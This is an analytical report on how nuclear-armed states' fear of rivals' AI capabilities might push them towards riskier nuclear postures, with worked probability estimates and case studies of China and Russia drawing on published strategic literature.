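# How much do nuclear posture changes driven by fear of AI raise the annual probability of nuclear use?

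## What is being estimated

A state's nuclear posture is how it deploys its nuclear forces, how ready it keeps them, and who may order their use under what conditions. The leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states revise these arrangements when they perceive new threats. Since the late 2010s, some strategists have worried that artificial intelligence (AI) will help a rival find, blind or disarm a state's nuclear forces, and that the frightened state will respond with a posture that makes nuclear war more likely. This report estimates how much posture changes driven by this fear raise the annual probability of nuclear use.

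Suppose a state hides its missiles by moving them around on trucks. Its leaders fear that a rival using AI to sort satellite and drone images can track most of the trucks, so they shorten the launch procedure to let the missiles leave before an attack destroys them. The shorter procedure also leaves less time to discover that a warning is false. The quantity being estimated is how much this change raises the probability that someone uses a nuclear weapon that year, compared with keeping the old procedure.

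Russia has made some posture changes of this kind. According to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, around 2000 Moscow expected its mobile missiles to survive an American attack and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. Russia later invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and leaned towards launching during an American attack instead of riding it out, apparently because it worried about American threats to the mobile missiles. AI was only one of the American technologies that worried Russian planners, and separating its effect from that of the others is a large part of the difficulty in this estimate.

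### Posture and the fear of being disarmed

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with nuclear weapons. When two enemies both have it, neither can expect to gain from a large first attack, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. Counterforce, an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, threatens this arrangement. Military planners have long considered such an attack, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Accurate missiles made fixed silos vulnerable decades ago, so the United States, Russia and China put part of their forces on submarines and mobile launchers, which survive by being hard to find. AI matters because finding them largely means sifting sensor data.

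Fear of a rival's AI can have effects even if the AI doesn't work. Geist and Lohn argue that adversaries' perceptions of AI matter at least as much as its real abilities, and that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A state cannot inspect its rival's software, so prudent planners assume the worse case.

A state that doubts its second strike can build more weapons, hide them better, raise the alert level by keeping more of them ready to fire at short notice, or plan to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish two versions of the last option by the evidence each requires. Under launch on warning, leaders may fire on a signal from one type of sensor, either satellites that detect the heat of a launch or radars that detect missiles in flight.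 Under launch under attack, they wait for signals from both types.

Waiting for the second family of sensors screens out more false alarms but takes minutes. Decision time is the time left between the warning and the last moment at which a coordinated launch is possible. Barrett and colleagues estimate it at up to half an hour, in an optimistic case, for a missile fired from another continent, and at effectively zero for one fired from a submarine close to the coast. A state that moves from launch under attack to launch on warning gains decision time but acts on less reliable warnings.

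Leaders can also predelegate, which means authorizing commanders or an automatic system in advance to launch without a fresh order from the top. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*). The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, in case an attack killed its leaders. Once switched on in a crisis, it monitored for the light, tremors and pressure of a nuclear explosion and checked whether the line to the leadership was still open. If the line was dead, authority passed to an officer in a bunker. Western analysts disagree about how fully the Soviet Union deployed it.

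### Three routes to nuclear use

These posture changes affect different kinds of nuclear use, which a single risk figure would hide. Barrett and colleagues distinguish these kinds by what leaders know and order. In inadvertent use, leaders wrongly believe they are under attack and launch what they think is a counterattack. In deliberate use, leaders choose to launch with a broadly correct understanding of the facts. Unauthorised use is a launch or detonation that leaders did not order, because of an accident, a theft or an officer who exceeds his authority.

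A leader who fires first because he expects the enemy to disarm him next week makes a deliberate choice, even if he has misjudged the enemy, since he knows that no missiles are yet in the air. Nuclear use is also deliberate when a state responds to conventional bombing that has crossed a line its opponent did not know about. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, but the launch itself is deliberate, and *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) also groups it with intentional first strikes. If an officer with predelegated launch authority mistakes a terrorist's bomb for an American attack and launches, the use is inadvertent if he stays within his instructions and unauthorised if he goes beyond them.

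Baum and colleagues define nuclear war as an attack by one state on another with nuclear weapons, so they count an accidental explosion only if it starts such a war. "Any nuclear use" also includes accidental explosions that don't start a war, so figures based on the two definitions are not interchangeable.

### Rates, probabilities and the size of the event

The natural unit for adding up these risks is the annual rate, meaning the expected number of events a year. A rate is not a probability. It can exceed one, as the rate of false alarms does, while a probability cannot. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in a given period is

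P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

With a rate of 0.01 a year, the formula gives a probability of just under 0.01 for one year, 0.095 for ten years and 0.632 for a hundred. Baum and colleagues use these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates of nuclear risk. When the annual rate is small, it is nearly the same as the annual probability, and most writers use the two interchangeably without harm.

Over longer periods, the probability of nuclear use rises by a smaller proportion than the rate does. Suppose a posture change raises the annual rate in the example by a fifth, from 0.01 to 0.012. The probability over a decade rises from 9.5 to 11.3 per cent, still nearly a fifth. Over a century it rises from 63 to 70 per cent, only about a tenth, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. A claim that some policy raises the risk by 20 per cent therefore has a clear meaning only when it refers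 to the rate. Rates for separate routes to nuclear use can also be added, so the total is the sum of the inadvertent, deliberate and unauthorised rates.

The constant rate is a simplification. Nuclear danger is concentrated in crises, so an annual figure averages a few dangerous weeks with many quiet ones. A posture may add risk only during crises.

The historical record also can't give us the rate directly. Baum and colleagues counted one nuclear war in 72 years, which would suggest an annual rate of one in 72. But the United States invented the weapon during that war and had no nuclear-armed enemy, and neither condition can return. Researchers therefore have to build estimates from the steps that lead to a launch, some of which have happened often enough to count.

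The probability also depends on how large an event is being counted. One weapon fired at a warship and an exchange of hundreds of warheads are both nuclear use, but only the exchange is sure to be a catastrophe, meaning more than 10 million deaths. Martin Hellman, an engineer who modelled a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis, put the probability that first use leads to full-scale war between 0.1 and 0.5. If such crises led to first use at a rate of 0.001 a year, they would lead to full-scale war at a rate between 0.0001 and 0.0005 a year. Hellman's range is only a rough guide to the gap between the probabilities of nuclear use and catastrophe, because full-scale war between the United States and Russia is not the only way to pass 10 million deaths.

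Barrett and colleagues leave that step out. In their model, the launching side believes that a nuclear attack has already begun, so there is no chance for restraint after a first small use. They make no finer distinction elsewhere. A small mistaken launch is conceivable, but the usual fear is of a large one, because Russia and the United States can each fire hundreds of missiles within minutes. Two posture changes can therefore add equally to the chance of any nuclear use but very unequally to the chance of catastrophe. If a state lets battlefield commanders fire short-range weapons, much of the added risk may be of limited use. If it adopts launch on warning for its intercontinental missiles, most of the added risk is of catastrophe.

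### From fear to a net change in risk

The causal chain has four links. Leaders fear that a rival's AI threatens their forces, now or later. They change their posture because of it. The new posture alters the rate of each route to nuclear use, raising some rates and lowering others. These changes sum to a net change in risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) briefly describes the first two links, arguing that AI-based intelligence could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that nuclear powers would then inch towards hair-trigger alert. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper on the United States and Russia, covers the third link without reference to AI. He argues that Russia's worry about the survival of its forces makes its leaders more likely to launch on warning when faced with a serious-looking false alarm.

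The estimate should include any change in the risk of deliberate attack as well as the added danger of a mistake. High alert may strengthen deterrence and so lower the rate of deliberate attack, as Baum and colleagues point out, while it raises the rate of accidental launch, and the best alert level depends on which effect is larger. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that keeping missiles on high alert brings no appreciable security benefit. If so, the danger of a mistake would be nearly all there was to count, but many strategists would dispute the claim. Measures that cut the risk of a mistaken launch also need checking for their effect on intentional war, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group, warned when it summarised the work of Barrett and colleagues.

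Some responses to fear could even lower the total probability of nuclear use. Russian forces that are harder to destroy would give Russian leaders less reason to fire early, so Barrett suggests that the United States might welcome Russian spending on survivability. He also reports the argument that leaders who trust Dead Hand to retaliate after their deaths feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. But the system could also be triggered falsely, and one of the triggers he considers is a meteorite strike near Moscow. Whether the net change is positive or negative is therefore an open question for each posture and each state, and an estimate that assumes an increase could get the direction wrong.

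### The world without the fear

To say how much risk the fear of AI adds is to compare two worlds. One is the actual world. The other has the same states, quarrels, weapons and AI systems, but no leader in it sets nuclear posture out of fear of a rival's AI. The difference between the annual rates in the two worlds is the added risk. Divided by the rate in the actual world, it gives the attributable share. If the rate were 0.0100 with the fear and 0.0095 without it, the fear would account for 5 per cent of the risk. (Both figures are invented for the example.)

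The estimate counts a posture change only if, without fear of AI, it would have happened later or not at all. It is not enough that officials mention AI when they explain the change. Barrett notes that Russian concern about an American first strike grew after 2006, when the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in print that the United States could destroy Russia's arsenal in a disabling attack. That was years before the present wave of AI. If missile defence and accurate conventional weapons would have led Russia to the same posture at the same date, fear of AI adds no risk, however often Russian generals speak of it. If fear of AI only brought the change forward from 2035 to 2030, the added risk lasts five years. Where two fears were each necessary, removing either one removes the whole change, so shares calculated separately for several causes can sum to more than 100 per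 cent.

Even if we were fairly sure of the relative increase in risk, the absolute increase would be very uncertain, because it also depends on the background risk. Barrett and colleagues give a 90 per cent interval of 0.0002 to 0.07 for the annual probability of a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia. A 10 per cent relative increase would add 0.00002 at the bottom of that interval and 0.007 at the top, which is 350 times as much.

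### Fear of AI and use of AI

Much of the literature on AI and nuclear weapons is about what happens when a state puts AI into its own warning, planning and command systems, not about posture changes driven by fear of AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. An algorithm might detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time, but it might also report a false attack to an operator who has learned to trust it. Neither effect depends on fear of a rival's AI, and a state that buys such a system to save staff has not made an AI-motivated posture shift.

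The risk from putting AI in nuclear forces belongs in this estimate when fear of AI drives the adoption. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes that the less confidence a state has in its second strike, the likelier it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar suggestion about weaker states that are losing ground. If Pakistan, say, handed part of a launch decision to a machine, the resulting risk would count if it did so because it believed that Indian AI could find its missiles, but not if it was only making up for a small arsenal or a weaker army. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect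 nuclear stability, so sorting motives this way is for now a matter of judgement.

Russia's nuclear-powered undersea drone Poseidon, first known as Status-6, is hard to classify. Geist and Lohn read it as an attempt to exploit AI in response to American counterforce and missile defences, since the weapon must find its own way across an ocean. On that reading, Russia used AI out of fear, but the fear was of American power in general. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a motive that has nothing to do with being disarmed. A leader's threat of nuclear war may not be believed, because carrying it out would be suicidal. He can make it more believable by handing the launch to a machine that does not weigh the consequences. A state that automated its forces for that purpose would raise nuclear risk through AI, but not out of fear of a rival's AI.

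## Theoretical arguments that fear of AI would change nuclear posture

For fear of AI to change a nuclear posture, leaders must imagine something specific that a rival's AI could do to their forces and decide that changing the posture is better than living with the danger. The arguments about both steps are mostly theoretical. Analysts disagree more about how much states would fear AI and what they would do about it than about whether fear would make them respond.

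### What leaders might fear

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discussed three ways AI might help an attacker against a nuclear-armed rival in an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. AI might help the attacker destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It might also help the attacker break the system that carries launch orders, or shoot down any missiles the rival fires back.

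Crews hide mobile missile launchers under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. AI is already good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to find them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and it can train algorithms on photographs of launchers that China has paraded through Beijing. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so an algorithm that shrinks this area reduces the number of warheads he needs, even if it can't find the launcher's exact position. Horowitz doubts that this would be enough. The attacker would still have to send each launcher's position to a weapon and hit the launcher before it moved, and he would have to do this for every launcher at the same time.

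Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The fear is that AI could combine faint traces that reveal little separately, such as a sound on sonar, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, and a slight surface wake that satellite radar might pick up. Horowitz adds that a state could lay sensors in advance across narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but he thinks laying enough of them would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years. Horowitz says the danger to both submarines and launchers will be greater if AI and the related technologies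 improve faster than most experts assume.

A rival could also attack the nuclear command system without finding any missiles. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and also the hardest to judge. Even an intrusion that only delayed the order to retaliate would give an attacker more time to hunt launchers and submarines. But these networks are probably among a state's best defended. An intruder would have to remain undetected inside them for a long time and could never test the software on the real target.

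Missile defence may have to track and hit hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound in less than half an hour. AI could help to predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys. But an extra decoy usually costs less than an extra interceptor, and a rival can run misleading missile tests to spoil the data that the algorithms train on. A large defence also takes years to build, where rivals can see it. Lalwani and Winter-Levy therefore expect attackers to keep the advantage. Still, a defence that fails against hundreds of missiles might stop a handful, which may be all that a state expects to have left after suffering a first strike.

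Horowitz describes a fear that AI could speed up conventional war so much that leaders lose before they have time to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. This fear could push them towards launch on warning or predelegation even if their missiles were safe from detection. He counters that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. That argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share a command system, because an attack on one then endangers the other.

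A sudden jump in AI capability would intensify all of these fears. Winter-Levy compares how fast one state turns AI progress into military advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If the advantage comes first, the rivals are vulnerable until they adapt. They would notice if a state were filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice if it became much better at analysing data it already collected. They could therefore miss a breakthrough, and they could not be sure that none had happened.

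AI may cause a smaller jump in military power, or less fear of one, than these arguments assume. Even if the technology arrives suddenly, armed forces need time to test new systems and rewrite their plans. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would let a state dominate a rival only slightly behind. They add that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction while it remains theoretical.

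### Why belief may matter more than capability

There is a simple reason why perceptions of AI could matter as much as its real abilities, as Geist and Lohn argued in 2018. An attacker needs near-certainty before he acts, while a defender will worry about much less. A calculation with invented figures shows how wide the gap is. Suppose a state has 100 mobile missiles, and its rival's attack would destroy each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then

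P(no missile survives) = p^100

If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 missiles, its chance of destroying them all is 0.6 per cent, so it can be almost sure of retaliation. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95 per cent chance against each one. But at 95 per cent, the defender expects only five missiles to survive, and the attacker's missile defences might stop those. A tracking system that no sane attacker would rely on can therefore still badly alarm the defender. Assuming independence also makes the defender look safer than it may be. If all the launchers share a weakness, such as a radio signal that an algorithm can detect, the attacker may find them all together.

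The defender's reason for alarm depends partly on what the attacker would count as success. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute in which most academic strategists think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty, so threatening the enemy's weapons is worthwhile even without hope of destroying them all. A Russian or Chinese planner who believes the United States would act on this policy has reason to worry long before American AI is close to perfect.

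A leader will also find it hard to measure the threat from a rival's AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a state can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise. Two governments may draw different conclusions about who is ahead from the same evidence. Officials' public statements then matter more, which is why Lalwani advises governments to be careful about claiming that they must be first to build an AI wonder weapon.

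Horowitz expects users of a new military technology to overrate it at first, underrate it after some disappointments even as it improves, and judge it correctly only later. In the American Civil War, Union generals underrated newer rifles, preferring muzzle-loaders when better ones were already mature. Horowitz is writing about the trust that armed forces place in their own systems. If rivals' opinions followed the same course, fear of AI would peak before AI could do much harm to nuclear forces and subside as the threat became real, so posture changes would come at the wrong time. The early period could still be dangerous. Horowitz warns that governments that overrate their AI surveillance may take more chances in a crisis. Their rivals would be right to fear that, even if the surveillance worked badly.

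### Why deterrence may survive

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that AI probably will not end nuclear deterrence. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, they stress that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos within a short time, without a rehearsal. One surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an adviser who said that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon. Even a successful attack on the leadership might fail to prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed.

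The defender can also respond, often cheaply, by draping netting over roads, building vehicles that look like launchers, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, has since argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset its gains in surveillance. The political scientist James Fearon goes further, arguing that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

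Winter-Levy makes a strong case that leaders would be unwise to attempt a disarming strike, but his argument is less reassuring about posture. Deterrence survives because threatened states keep adapting, and some of those adaptations are the posture changes at issue here. He expects states that feel less secure to disperse their launchers and build more warheads and decoys. He calls this a form of nuclear arms racing, which would add to distrust and raise the risk of accidents. So even if he is right that deterrence will survive, fear of AI could still make some nuclear forces more dangerous.

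Horowitz expects a state's response to depend on how confident it is in its second strike. AI may give a nuclear force more speed or endurance but make it less reliable, and a state that already trusts its second strike gains little from that tradeoff. He suggests that American confidence may help explain why senior US officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions. In 2016, for instance, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21.

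His other main example fits the argument less well. He links Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers to its conventional weakness, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is different from doubting that its missiles would survive. Horowitz also argues that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers. North Korea is both insecure and autocratic, so its choices could not show whether insecurity or distrust of its soldiers caused them.

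### From insecurity to hair-trigger alert

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more pessimistic. In *Against racing to AGI*, they predict that nuclear powers will drift towards hair-trigger alert because each has to assume a higher risk of losing its weapons, and so takes ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. An AI race makes this worse because hurried governments give less attention to reducing risk and have less time to calm a crisis or negotiate an agreement. In two later arguments written with Matthew Rendall, they add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch.

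The weak point in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is the step from feeling vulnerable to raising alert levels. They treat higher alert as the natural consequence, but do not explain why a vulnerable state would prefer quicker launch to better concealment. Their argument is most convincing for a state that has run out of places to hide its nuclear forces, or has no time to find new ones.

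Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a period in which AI automates research and technology advances very fast. It draws on Fearon's idea that states sometimes fight because they cannot trust each other's promises. A state about to gain overwhelming power may promise not to abuse it, but nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. A rival that is falling behind may then conclude that time is running short and that it should start a war before the gap becomes too wide. It might decide this before the dangerous technology exists, and it might be mistaken about the technology.

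Cotton-Barratt writes about decisions to start a war and does not discuss alert levels. His argument is relevant to posture because a state that wants to keep the option of striking early needs forces that are ready to strike. It therefore applies mainly to deliberate use, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are closer to describing a launch by mistake. Rendall et al. doubt that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival over something as apparently harmless as an AI programme, but they think it might run a serious risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if the rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

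As a crude starting point, Cotton-Barratt suggests that AI might be as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If each outcome had a 50% chance, the expected annual risk would be about five times its present level, since the average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05. Someone can therefore be quite unsure whether AI will raise or lower the risk and still expect a higher risk on average. The numbers are illustrative and cover all the possible effects of rapid AI progress, not only posture changes.

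### Guest's four pathways

In *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, a Rethink Priorities blog post drafted in 2022 and edited in 2023, Oliver Guest tried to divide the risk among four pathways. He thought that nuclear war over the next 30 years was about 30 per cent likelier than it would be if none of the pathways had any effect. This estimate assumes that nobody builds transformative AI, so it leaves out the kind of sudden jump that worries Cotton-Barratt. Guest says that his figures are his own opinion and are not based on a formal model.

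He assigns about 45 per cent of the added risk to a weaker second strike, through either AI-enabled hacking or better tracking. Another 30 per cent comes from delegating launch decisions to AI. A further 20 per cent comes from worse information, for example if someone hacks a warning system or spreads a convincing fake video. The last 5 per cent comes from conventionally armed autonomous weapons, which might cause an incident that escalates or make a weaker state rely more on its nuclear weapons. Applied to the 30 per cent total, these shares give increases of 13.5, 9, 6 and 1.5 per cent.

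Posture changes driven by fear of AI account for only some of this. Guest says that perceived vulnerability would be enough for the second-strike pathway, which matches Geist and Lohn. But he describes a stronger temptation to strike first, and leaders could yield to it without having changed their posture beforehand. Militaries might delegate because they fear a rival's AI, or because they have always feared that an enemy would kill the leadership. Counting both pathways in full gives an increase of 22.5 per cent, and the part due to AI-motivated posture changes is probably well below that. One case from Guest's pathway of worse information also belongs here. Leaders who suspect that a rival has hacked their warning system may distrust it even when it shows no attack, and may prepare to launch without any warning.

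Guest also gives reasons, of varying strength, to doubt three of the pathways, all except the one about worse information. He notes that the United States could apparently track Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War and that no nuclear strike followed. That is some evidence against a rush to strike first, but little evidence about whether the Soviet Union changed its posture. He also suggests that moral norms, more than deterrence, may have kept nuclear weapons unused. If so, a weaker second-strike capability would raise the risk of war less, but it would affect posture just as much as long as leaders believed that their safety depended on retaliation.

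His argument about autonomous weapons is stronger. Armies want these weapons partly for places where communications are poor, and poor communications make it hard for a clash between machines to escalate to the nuclear level within seconds. Nuclear-armed states have also fought without using nuclear weapons. Both points support his decision to give the pathway so little weight.

### What a frightened state would do

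How a state responds depends first on what it fears. Netting, decoys and frequent movement help against an enemy who can track launchers, but not against one who can block the launch order. For that, a state needs spare communication links, deeper bunkers or commanders with authority to launch on their own. Against better missile defences, it can add warheads and decoys or find a route around the defences, as Russia hopes to do with its Poseidon drone. Launch on warning addresses all three fears. Missiles that have already launched can't be found on the ground, an order that has already gone out is harder to block, and a full salvo is more likely to overwhelm missile defences than the few missiles that survive an attack.

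Launch on warning is attractive because of that breadth and because states can adopt it quickly. A state that already has warning sensors and quick-firing missiles only has to change its plans and training, whereas quieter submarines take years to design and build. Slower AI progress gives a state more time for measures that protect its weapons without shortening anyone's decision time. A state that suddenly discovers a gap can use only the measures it can order at once, including higher alert, launch on warning and predelegation. A fast jump in AI is therefore the most dangerous source of fear, at least for states that notice it.

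Measures to protect nuclear weapons also create dangers. Winter-Levy mentions that crews who drive their launchers faster to avoid tracking will have more accidents. A state that cuts radio traffic so a rival can intercept less also makes its own forces harder to supervise. In a crisis, it might attack satellites to give its launchers time to move, which Lalwani calls provocative. She thinks such an attack is less likely in peacetime.

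The most obvious drawback of delegating launch decisions to a machine is that leaders lose control of them. Horowitz thinks this would deter most leaders, because they want freedom to act in a war and armies want full control of their most destructive weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that no government is likely to delegate the decision, partly because training data is scarce and an enemy might easily fool the machine. Guest got a similar impression from the notes of workshops held by the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, where the officials taking part seemed to think the idea crazy, though he allows that they had an incentive to say so. He also points out that a state could pretend to have automated its launches, since rivals cannot easily check, and so gain the benefit without the risk.

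These objections apply mainly to machines. States have delegated launch authority to human commanders before, and doing so suits a state that fears for its leaders and has no other way to guarantee retaliation. A state without warning satellites or long-range radars cannot usefully launch on warning, so if it also cannot afford to hide its missiles better, delegation may be its quickest remaining option. Horowitz mentions that small nuclear powers could also use uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out for months. These might survive better than weapons that often return to base, but they would carry nuclear weapons with no person on board.

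A state that feared a surprise attack might respond more safely by buying AI warning systems. These might detect a launch sooner, so the state might feel less need to fire quickly. But it would have to trust them, and according to Horowitz, armed forces may distrust good systems for years after bad ones have failed them.

The Cold War provides a rough precedent. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green finding that, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people generally realise. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them, but the American advantage ended without ever coming close to allowing a splendid first strike. This suggests that a threatened state can fix such a weakness in time if it knows about it and its rival does not improve too fast.

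If AI persuaded a state that its missile trucks and submarines were no longer safe, it could move its missiles into silos. Guest lists silos among his reasons for calm, because they don't depend on hiding and better tracking doesn't make them more vulnerable. But he adds that they push strongly towards launch on warning, since an enemy knows exactly where they are. The state would avoid the danger of being tracked but adopt the posture most exposed to a false alarm.

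## What nuclear-armed states have changed, and the reasons they give

China may already have made a move of this kind. Since March 2020 it has been building 320 missile silos across three fields in its northern deserts, and it is acquiring the satellites and radars that would let it launch from them on warning of an attack. It is much less clear whether fear of AI played any part. The role of AI is also unclear for the other nuclear-armed states, which have changed a good deal in recent years but explain their reasons only in general terms.

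*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of the yearbook of the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, lists the usual reasons for modernising an arsenal. Weapons wear out, armed forces want new capabilities, media hype and corporate lobbyists influence decisions, and few treaties remain to restrain anyone. Perhaps the most important reason is that every nuclear-armed state wants to keep a secure second strike as its rivals' offensive and defensive weapons improve. The list does not include AI, but an AI system that could find missiles would be one such improvement, so fear of AI could be part of the last reason without anyone mentioning it.

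This section sorts the evidence for an AI motive into three grades. The motive is *stated* where officials or official documents name a rival's AI as a reason for the change. It is *inferred* where outside analysts link the change to a rival's AI, or where a country's own scholars write about AI in a way that suggests the link. It is *absent* where the people who explain the change give only other reasons.

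### China

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, about 20 more than a year earlier. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China is building 30 silos for liquid-fuel missiles, in addition to the 320 desert silos for solid-fuel missiles, which can be launched quickly. The Pentagon says that more than 100 of the desert silos probably hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though it could have happened between pictures. They can match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

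China keeps its forces less ready than the United States and Russia do. It stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers, though SIPRI thinks up to 34 may be with operational forces. China calls its normal alert level "moderate". In April 2026 it told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, would raise the level if the country came under nuclear threat.

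The Pentagon believes that China intends to adopt launch on warning, which Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike". It cites the silos, early-warning satellites (probably five) and exercises in which missile units practise such launches. In a November 2021 drill, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. The published account did not specify whether the battalion's role was nuclear or conventional.

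Kristensen and colleagues think the evidence fits another reading just as well, in which China wants to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis but does not plan to fire on warning. For decades it has had silo-based missiles that it would have armed in a crisis and tried to launch before an enemy destroyed them. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a study from the Center for Global Security Research at an American weapons laboratory, also cautions that some US officials have assumed the worst about Chinese policy because they know so little about it. The two readings imply very different levels of nuclear risk, because a standing plan to launch on warning would expose China to every serious false alarm, while a plan for quick launch in a crisis adds danger only during crises.

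China gives survival as its reason. Its November 2025 arms control white paper repeats its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its claim to keep its forces at the minimum level that security requires. According to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, SIPRI, 2026), the white paper also describes efforts to improve early warning, command and control, rapid response and the ability of missiles to get past defences, so missile defence is probably one of China's worries. The government has barely acknowledged the silos. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the silo fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that fear of precision strikes influenced where China built them. Chinese military texts also call nuclear weapons a "strategic counterbalance", which may mean that Beijing wants them partly for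 the influence they give it in world politics.

The connection with AI comes from Chinese scholars. Saalman reports that some of them worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify arms races. A 2018 Tsinghua University report argued that the instability AI might cause had technical solutions, such as strengthening silos to survive a first strike. China started on its new silo fields less than two years later. The timing is suggestive, but the report was about states in general, and it also argued that better reconnaissance could steady relations between governments that don't trust each other.

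China's other nuclear projects are evidence against AI as its main motive. If its leaders were convinced that AI had made mobile launchers and submarines easy to find, they would have good reason to move money out of both. Instead, China has built new bases for mobile launchers and is building more missile submarines. A government that was merely unsure about AI might do the same, so this argument rules out only a strong belief that AI has made these weapons easy to find.

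China's build-up may also reduce some risks. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about losing it and therefore less likely to overreact.

### Russia

Kristensen and Korda put Russia's usable stockpile at perhaps 4,400 warheads. Much of Russia's nuclear programme replaces Soviet-era missiles, submarines and bombers, and parts of it are going badly. The Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile, is more than eight years late, and a failed test in 2025 damaged its launch site.

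Russia and the United States both keep silo-based missiles and warning systems that allow them to launch before an attack lands, and both governments call this necessary and stabilising. They argue that one missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy up to ten silos, so a state that waits may lose many of its best weapons. They have made this argument for decades, and it does not involve AI. Geist and Lohn do include AI in their explanation of Russia's return to silos, as one of several American technologies that seemed to threaten Russia's mobile missiles. This is an inference by outsiders, but it is the most specific one available for any Russian change.

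In November 2024, Russia revised its published nuclear doctrine. The previous version already allowed the president to order a launch on reliable data that ballistic missiles were heading for Russia or an ally. The new one appears to widen the circumstances in which Russia could use nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda attribute the new wording to the war in Ukraine, and add that the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons there could increase its reliance on nuclear ones.

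Russia has also kept developing its more exotic weapons. In October 2025 it announced tests of the Poseidon undersea drone and the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and on 1 November it launched the Khabarovsk, a submarine that will carry Poseidon. Geist and Lohn attribute Russia's development of Poseidon to American counterforce capabilities and missile defences.

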